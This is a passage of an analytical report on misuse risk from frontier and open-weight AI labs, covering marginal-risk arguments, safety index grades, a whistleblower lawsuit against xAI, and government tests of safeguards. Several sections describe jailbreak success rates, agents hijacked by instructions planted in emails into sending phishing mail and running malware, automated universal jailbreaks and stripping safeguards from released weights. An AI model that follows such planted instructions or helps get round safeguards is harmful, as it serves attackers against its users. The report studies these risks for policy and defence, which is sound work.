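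These estimates depend on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 but its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026, so its lag was about two months shorter in hacking than overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on publicly available questions.

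A developer can also change one capability without changing the rest. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing the weights. The model's high general score may therefore overstate how useful it is to hackers, although someone with the weights might be able to train the ability back in. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities.

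A newcomer usually brings the danger forward by less than the full gap between the leaders and open-weight models, because it is often behind the leaders too. If its model is two months behind and open-weight models are three months behind, attackers get a given capability one month early. If open-weight models are instead six to seven months behind, as in Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, attackers get it four to five months early. If attackers with that capability had a 1% chance each month of succeeding in a severe attack (another invented figure), one extra month would add 1 percentage point to the probability of such an attack, and five months would add 4.9.

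The strongest defence of the newcomer is that a few months make little difference if the capability will spread anyway. How much difference they make depends on whether anyone uses the time. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If defenders are repairing software, for instance, and the repairs take six weeks, a month matters a great deal.

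The effect also lasts as long as the lab keeps releasing models. If a lab with weak safeguards stays four months ahead of the open-weight models, attackers stay four months ahead of where they would otherwise be. The lab's lead grows if open-weight developers slow down or remove dangerous abilities from their models, as Moonshot says it did.

### GLM-5.3 as a real example

The risk a lab adds depends partly on whether attackers can use the models that already exist. GLM-5.3 could add risk because many attackers could not freely use the leaders' models, even though it was six to seven months behind them and so added nothing in underlying capability. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help, only to a group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

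In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build such exploits too. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they acknowledged that defenders could also use it.

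The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and benefits if customers and governments regard open ones as dangerous. But Epoch AI has published evidence that supports the same conclusion. It used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. CAISI had also found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits.

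Kapoor and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, but they were writing about the models of early 2024. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that improvements in the models would not dramatically change the balance between the two. Both assumptions need checking again for models that can write a complete exploit on their own.

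Z.ai, which has a stake in how much scrutiny open-weight models receive, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework applies marginal risk much as Kapoor and colleagues did, concluding that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that match it and lighter measures for those well below it. But the risk of misuse depends on how far a model exceeds what attackers can already get, so this scale could prescribe too little testing for a model like the newcomer's in the example, which was less capable than the leaders' models but much easier to misuse.

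Tse and colleagues add that Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. This early access gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't reduce what attackers can do with the weights after release.

### When attackers do not simply take the best model

The formula assumes that attackers always find and use the most helpful model. A newcomer that merely matches an existing model adds no risk only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues applied the same three conditions to competitor clauses.

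Suppose half of all would-be attackers don't know about the open-weight model worth 70 and use a famous chatbot worth 60 instead. If a new lab's model is also worth 70 and is widely advertised, it adds 10 points for that half and nothing for the other half, whereas the formula would put its contribution at zero. A lab with a well-known owner or a popular app could therefore add risk even if its technology were no better than what anyone can download.

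Switching to an open-weight model is harder for less skilled attackers. The largest open-weight models need powerful computers and some expertise, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among people with substantial resources. Suppose the difficulty of running the open-weight model makes it worth only 55 to a beginner. The beginner's best alternative is then the leaders' models at 60, so a closed model that gives 70 through an ordinary website adds 10 points. But these obstacles are shrinking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A skilled team can also remove a model's safeguards once and share the altered copy with everyone else. Money is a small obstacle for skilled attackers, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed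 model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people could misuse a combination of models to do things that none could do alone. In the running example, the leaders' model gives an attacker 60 points and the newcomer's gives 70, no more than the open-weight model. If the newcomer's model is better at a task that the others do badly, using them together might give 80 points. The newcomer then adds up to 10 points, although a test of its model alone would show no increase.

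Even if all three conditions fail, the basic argument still has some value, but its estimate of zero added risk is too low by an amount that depends on the attackers. The estimate is probably close to correct for a well-organised criminal group that already runs its own models, provided that the newcomer brings no complementary skill. It could be badly wrong for a beginner who uses whatever is familiar.

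### Many small additions

A rule that permits every small increase in risk does not limit the total. Suppose the capability already available to attackers scores 70, and a regulator allows any model that raises the score by no more than 3 points. One lab releases a model that raises it to 73, another raises it to 76, and after ten such releases it reaches 100. Every lab has obeyed the rule, because each release raised the baseline for the next.

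Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Tse and colleagues also accept that small increases in risk can compound across releases, even though their framework uses marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs.

A fixed baseline would make the trend visible. If the regulator compared every model with what attackers could get in 2023 (30 in the earlier table), the increase would be 43 points for the first release and 70 for the tenth. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers have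 not agreed on a shared baseline. An outsider therefore can't simply add up the increases that each developer reports.

The marginal risks of separate releases can also add up to less than the harm they cause together. Suppose that attackers have a model worth 70, and two smaller labs each release one worth 90 in the same week. If one lab had held its model back, attackers would still have had the other's, so each lab can truthfully say that it made no difference. Together they have added 20 points. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

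The calculation is also oddly lenient when the existing risk is high, because a lab can then add little to the total. One commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* expected each of three to ten developers to account for a third to a tenth of the total risk. Another disagreed and imagined three developers with independent probabilities of 80%. If those are probabilities of disaster, the first two developers produce a total risk of 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although most people would consider an 80% chance of disaster outrageous.

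The post compares AI labs to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If one such laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of other unsafe laboratories seems a poor excuse. The analogy fits loss of control better than misuse, because each lab is another place where an accident can start, whereas an attacker who has one suitable model may have little use for another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline of the usual kind, because they could not happen without AI.

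### Stricter ways to compare

European transport regulation has a comparative rule that does not allow risk to creep upwards. The rule, known as GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under GAMAB, the ten labs in the earlier example could not each have raised the score by 3 points, because even the first increase would have broken the rule.

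Applying the rule to AI would still require deciding which existing models count. The smaller lab in the example would have to keep its model's value to attackers no higher than 60 if the standard were the leaders' guarded models, or 70 if it were the best open-weight model. Using the open-weight model comes close to arguing that a lab may be as careless as its least careful competitor. Williams and colleagues doubt that this argument would persuade a regulator in another industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline getting permission to reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

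Even the stricter version would not limit the total risk from accidents. A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so if it is equally safe, the railway is no more dangerous than before. But a new AI model is usually added to existing models, so a sixth lab exactly as careful as the other five would satisfy the principle and still add another chance of losing control of a model.

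Some industries instead set limits that do not depend on what competitors do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

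Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for such limits to be the only basis for deciding whether a lab may release a model. They suggest using the limits to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A developer would work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, then require stronger safeguards for any model that reached it.

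A limit on each lab's risk would also have to depend on the number of labs. Suppose a government would accept a 1% annual chance of disaster from all frontier developers combined, and the labs' failures are independent. Five labs could each have an annual risk of about 0.20%. If a sixth joined them, the limit for every lab would have to fall to about 0.17%, so the careful labs would have to do more to reduce their risk.

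## Do smaller frontier labs do less on safety?

Outsiders have no comparable figures for what frontier labs spend on safety, so they rely mostly on AI safety organisations' grades of the labs' published practices and promises. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both of the main assessments. Most of the labs with less computing power did badly in the broader assessment, but so did SpaceX's AI division, which can draw on tens of billions of dollars.

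### The 2026 safety index

The broader assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and grouped it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

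Grades follow the American school system, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0 points). Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. The grading scales set the same standard for companies of every size, so a small lab gets no credit for spending a larger share of its budget on safety.

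The table below also gives overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The index still lists SpaceX's AI division under its former name, xAI.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Risk assessment (2026) | Safety frameworks (2026) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | Yes |
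| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | No |

Even Anthropic got only a C+. The reviewers were harshest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

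The risk assessment grade reflects tests companies have carried out, not ones they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their tests for dangerous capabilities, run some of them on versions of the model without safeguards, and bring in outside testers. Meta does less of this. xAI had done some testing, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in it, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. The other four companies offered little or nothing to assess. None of the nine, including the leaders, had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm.

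Five of the nine labs had published a safety framework by June: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The reviewers found parts of xAI's useful, such as its thresholds for identifying risks. But the framework does not specify how crossing a threshold would affect a release decision or who would make that decision, so the index calls the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The index also reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI did not reply to the institute's survey, which asked companies to describe their safety teams, so it may have a team that the index missed. Still, a company with a large safety team would have good reason to mention it publicly, particularly when critics accuse it of neglecting safety.

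xAI's overall rank makes it look worse on severe risks than the reviewers judged it to be. It beat Z.ai and Alibaba on both risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains closest to the question of whether a lab prepares for a catastrophe. It came below them overall because it got an F for current harms, where they each got a C-, after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children.

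### How far to trust the grades

The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Not answering can lower a grade directly, because answering is itself one of the indicators, and indirectly, because reviewers have less information. But companies that do little on safety may also be the least willing to answer questions about it. Answering alone does not seem to help much, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not and scored 0.87.

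The same doubt applies to the fall in xAI's score from 1.17 to 0.65 in about seven months. xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions. Between the two latest editions, its grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F, which may mean it did less, disclosed less, or both. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. The half-point drop is therefore an imprecise measure of how much xAI's conduct changed.

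The index leaves out some important precautions. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the institute could not grade it. Theft of the weights is the danger that depends least on a lab's size, so the index is least informative where a small lab could plausibly do as much damage as a large one. The institute also could not check whether the companies' own statements were true.

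The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has its own views on AI. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) announced the results of its "Keep the Future Human" creative contest alongside the previous index. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These views have some influence on what the index measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and another covers its response to proposed safety laws. A lab could test its models thoroughly and still do badly on both. Mistral's leaders tend to play down the risks of frontier AI, so the company was likely to lose marks from this panel.

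These objections matter more for the overall scores than for the risk assessment grades, whose indicators concern specific tests. Knowing how much the reviewers disagreed would help, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Published policies may be a poor measure of Chinese companies' safety work, because these companies are subject to binding rules and official standards and may see less need than American companies do for voluntary promises. For this reason, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. However, it found that no binding national rule in China explicitly dealt with frontier risks or set out how companies should assess them. A Chinese lab could therefore follow every rule without having a plan for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

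### Scores for written promises

A narrower study avoids some of these problems by looking only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scored all twelve frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They chose this scope partly because big companies publish more material of every kind, which could give those companies an advantage in a wider comparison.

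The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept. Each score could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with lower marks for vague wording such as "may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

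The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying what others already did.

xAI's result is more uneven than its total suggests. It scored 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, and 21% for analysing them, the same as Anthropic. For treating risks, which covers safeguards, security and monitoring, it scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve. On paper, then, xAI described the dangers about as well as some of the leaders but committed itself to much less in response.

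METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a similar pattern in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all nine. xAI had six. Its framework lacked conditions for halting a model's development, a schedule for testing, and a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests. Without that last commitment, a developer might underestimate a model's capabilities by not trying hard enough to bring them out.

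A company may not keep the promises in its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a developer has tested a model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, omitted the draft's thresholds. A framework can also understate a lab's precautions, because the lab may not write them all down.

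The study could not score companies that had published no framework. Mistral and Z.ai had promised frameworks at Seoul but had not produced them, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Z.ai has since helped write a risk management framework for open-weight models. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because the company replaced the policy that was scored in February 2026.

Of the five companies that appear in both assessments, Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last in each, and only the order of Google DeepMind and Meta differs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

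### Does size explain the scores?

If size means the wealth of the company behind the lab, larger labs did not score higher on the index on average. The AI operations of Google, Meta, Alibaba and SpaceX, all very large companies with other businesses, average 1.21, while the five companies that mainly develop AI average 1.32. Anthropic came first in both editions, although it is much smaller than Google.

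The twelve frameworks show a similar pattern. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, exactly the median, and the chipmaker Nvidia scored 16%. The start-ups Magic (11%) and Cohere (8%) were near the bottom, but so was Naver (10%), a large South Korean internet company.

When size is measured by computing power instead, the larger developers score higher on safety on average. Epoch AI's five largest frontier developers by this measure are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX. They average 1.78 in the index, against 0.64 for the other four. They also take the top five places on risk assessment and safety frameworks. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, so if computing power were unrelated to these grades, the chance of this result would be less than 1%.

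That calculation makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that a shortage of computing power causes labs to neglect safety. The five labs with the most computing power are all American, and the other four are Chinese or French. Three of those four also did not answer the survey. National rules, disclosure habits or a lack of money could each produce the same pattern, and nine companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

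The choice of companies also affects the average for smaller labs. The institute included Mistral in an index that must have at least one European company, and it left out Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has no products and whose stated purpose is safety. Adding one or two labs like Safe Superintelligence could change the average considerably.

A company's safety work seems to depend at least as much on its leaders' priorities as on its budget. Meta and xAI had nearly equal scores in December 2025. By July, Meta had gained 0.22 points and published a more detailed framework, while xAI had lost 0.52. Company size doesn't obviously explain either change. Anthropic told the institute that it began as a safety research lab. That description is flattering, but it fits the company's position in both assessments.

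Among the nine companies, the labs with less computing power had fewer visible results from their safety work in mid-2026. This does not establish that small labs are careless because they are small. SpaceX is the clearest counterexample, since it has the means to match the leaders on safety but had not done so.

### Staff, money and testing time

Figures for what labs put into safety would be a better test than grades, but hardly any exist. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in each of their technical safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic described several teams and Meta named two, all without giving headcounts.

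The only headcount, ten people, comes from one of the lower-scoring companies. It is unclear what share of the company's research staff that is, and nobody can compare the figure with OpenAI's or xAI's.

No comparable figures exist for the share of computing power or money that labs devote to safety. The institute did not ask about either in its survey. OpenAI volunteered two sums, but neither measures its own spending on making models safe. It has a $2 million budget for grants to outside researchers who study AI and mental health. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has also promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with protecting society from the risks of AI as one of its main aims. That money comes from the first part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health and curing disease.

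Two companies said in the survey that the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks. Their answers do not show how long their own staff spent on tests, or whether they delayed a release to finish them. There is no equivalent figure for xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

The timing of testing can matter as much as its length. OpenAI, which came second in the index, said that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Leaving that period without an outside check is dangerous if the model can escape its developers' control.

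A low overall score evidently does not mean that a lab does less of everything. Some of Z.ai's answers were better than OpenAI's. Z.ai said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to tell any outside body. Z.ai also claimed to have rehearsed its response to an AI emergency in the previous year and to have tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Nobody has verified these claims, and Z.ai still got an F for risk assessment.

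### The lawsuit against xAI and the new safeguards

According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, former employee Devin Kim sued xAI in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that the company had dismissed him in September 2025 for raising concerns about safety. Kim had joined xAI in 2024 and risen to a leadership position within months.

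Kim alleges that xAI's failure to prioritize safety made it almost certain to break the law, with possible results ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He mainly blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected the company to run proper safety tests, but Ba ignored this, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed, and fired Kim shortly before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

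No court had ruled on these claims when Reuters reported them, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to its requests for comment. Kim is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, so he has a financial and a professional interest in the case. But he was in a position to know what happened inside the company, and his account is consistent with the index's finding about xAI's safety team. That finding did not rely on his lawsuit, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence six days before he sued. If the allegation about Ba is true, the problem was not a lack of money or of instructions from the owner.

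In September 2026, SpaceX announced new safeguards in Grok 4.7, along with the record scores for blocking malicious requests that Deutscher reported. The index's grades don't reflect this announcement, which came more than three months after the index's cut-off date. xAI's low grades may therefore no longer describe every part of its work, especially since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found in July that attackers could break the safeguards of the earlier Grok 4.5, as well as those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

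However, better refusals would not address most of the reviewers' complaints. The reviewers also objected that no body had the authority to stop a release, that tests of automated AI research were missing, and that there was no visible plan for controlling more advanced systems.

### How capable the low scorers' models are

A low safety grade matters more if the lab's models are close to the frontier. Among the companies with failing grades, SpaceX has the strongest claim to being that close. In SpaceX's own tests, Grok 4.7 had mixed results against the leaders' models. Deutscher adds that it completed tasks on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, at a lower cost than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of capability, because SpaceX owns the company that created the benchmark and compared Grok 4.7 with expensive versions of the other two models. Overall, the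 results suggest that Grok 4.7 is near the leaders on some tasks and behind them on others.

Meta is harder to classify. In *AISN #77*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) grouped its Muse Spark 1.1 with Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 as the main new models of July 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which Kim leads, publishes the newsletter. The grouping shows that Meta was still releasing new models, but not that they were as good as OpenAI's.

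The other four labs, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, seem to be further behind, at least in the models they let people download. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months in general performance and six to seven months in hacking, so these labs' open-weight models were at least that far behind. These gaps may overstate how far behind the labs themselves are, because a lab could have a better model that it has not published.

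The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index for one more edition even though, in April 2026, the company had no model in what the institute called the top-10 capability frontier. The institute chose companies partly from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between models. It kept DeepSeek because the company was still investing heavily in research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date.

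The closed models of DeepSeek and Mistral, the two labs with the lowest scores, would therefore probably not add the most to what attackers can already get. SpaceX received a failing grade, and its models are much closer to the leaders'. DeepSeek and Mistral pose a different problem, because once they have published a model's weights, they cannot add the safeguards the reviewers found missing.

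## Does less spending on safety make models more dangerous?

A lab that spends less on safety doesn't necessarily make more dangerous models, because it might copy what other labs have learned, while a bigger spender might waste money on precautions that don't work. The most direct evidence comes from tests of how well different developers' models resist misuse, which suggest that a developer's effort makes a considerable difference, but that even well-protected models fail when skilled testers have enough time.

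### Fixed costs

Costs that don't depend on the number of customers, such as testing, take up a larger share of a small lab's revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a model and building its filters costs $30 million, monitoring costs 50 cents per user each year, and each user brings in $10 a year. A lab with a billion users earns $10 billion and spends $530 million on safety, or 5.3% of its revenue. A lab with 10 million users earns $100 million and has to spend $35 million, or 35%, for the same protection. If it spent only 5.3%, like the larger lab, it would have $300,000 left after monitoring to cover the $30 million cost of testing and filters.

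Real costs of this kind are rarely public, but an estimate exists for the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That excludes the investigators' time. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so it earned $400,000 about every day and a half. SpaceX's AI division earned that much about every seven minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

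Comparisons with revenue can exaggerate how hard it is for a lab to fund safety work, because investors can pay for it too. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026. A company worth that much could probably raise $30 million for testing if its leaders wanted to.

Misuse filters also need continual work from people with different skills. Some train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and others run the systems that monitor conversations. Still others look for and fix jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Developers may have to repeat much of this work for a new model.

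In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI measured how much difference such work can make. Its experts tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took them 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

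AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources its developer had put into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This makes it unlikely that better models are automatically safer, but the data don't measure effort, and AISI didn't report what each developer had spent. Its conclusion probably draws on what its staff saw while helping companies improve their safeguards, so outsiders can't fully check it.

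### Copying and wasted effort

A small lab doesn't have to invent its own safety methods. OpenAI has published Deliberative Alignment, a method of training models to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic has published Constitutional Classifiers, a method of monitoring conversations. AISI names both among the reasons for recent progress. Testing tools are even easier to get. AISI spent two years building its system for evaluating frontier models, then released parts of it as open-source software that a single researcher can use. Companies already use some of these tools.

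Safety frameworks are even easier to copy, since anyone can read the twelve that METR compared. But a lab could borrow most of the wording and have no one to run the tests it promised. Similarly, a published paper can explain how to build a filter, but the lab still needs staff to adapt it to its own model, deal with false alarms and respond when someone finds a way around it. Copying therefore saves a lab much more on research than on operation.

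Each extra dollar probably also helps less as spending rises. In an invented example, a model with no safeguards has an 8% chance of enabling a serious attack, and every $10 million spent on safeguards halves that chance. A small lab that spends $10 million reduces it to 4%. A large lab that spends $40 million reduces it to 0.5%, but its last $10 million removed only half a percentage point. The small lab reduced risk more per dollar, but its model is still eight times as likely to enable an attack. Diminishing returns are a good reason to persuade the small lab to spend another $10 million, which would remove two more percentage points.

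Even heavy spending has not produced a model that resists every attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced on its blog an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Good safeguards therefore mostly delay attackers and deter less skilled people. That can prevent a lot of misuse, but it may do little against an expert team.

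Safety spending can also reduce one risk without reducing others. AISI found that models were often much easier to misuse for other purposes than for biology, partly because companies had built some of their filters specifically for biological requests. A developer could spend heavily on those filters without making its model any less useful to a hacker.

Since developers can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models, money spent on training these models to refuse requests may be largely wasted. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though further training could sometimes restore the missing abilities. A lab that publishes its weights might therefore get more protection by spending a modest sum on filtering the training data than by spending much more on refusals.

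### Tests of Chinese developers' models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak on them, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

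CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

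A difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, but has several possible explanations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. Any extra filters on that service would therefore not have affected the results. The American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the announcement to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to be cautious about the presentation, but not strong evidence that the numbers are wrong.

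Timing may account for part of the difference. CAISI estimates that the best American models tend to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones in capability. AISI found its fortyfold difference between two leading models released only six months apart. If a lab's safeguards are also eight months behind, it could compare very badly with the current leaders even if it is as careful as they were eight months earlier. Weaker safeguards would still make its model easier to misuse, whatever the reason for the delay.

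CAISI's test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had more mixed results. The testers used 30 clearly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model to find the most effective. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it either, but it resisted for less time than the closed American models against attacks that an automated system designed specifically for it.

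GLM-5.2 did much worse when the wording of a request made the danger less obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Z.ai had evidently protected the model against people who openly state a malicious purpose, which a capable hacker doesn't need to do.

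These results count against a simple link between revenue and safety. Z.ai had little revenue compared with the leaders and reported only a small safety team, but its model resisted some attacks well. The results don't show how much Z.ai spent on safety. CAISI also tested the American models with their commercial filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. The comparison is realistic for people who download GLM-5.2, but it may overstate the American models' advantage over Z.ai's own service.

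The evidence on Moonshot is thinner. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking. But UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities, so the results can't show whether Moonshot's safeguards are worse than anyone else's. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship but not misuse safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the company's safeguards have improved.

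The capability results help show how much damage the missing safeguards could do. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. It also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. Attackers therefore gained less from Kimi K3's weak safeguards than they would have from equally weak safeguards on a leading model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these rates don't apply directly to a real company.

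### Tests of the leading platforms

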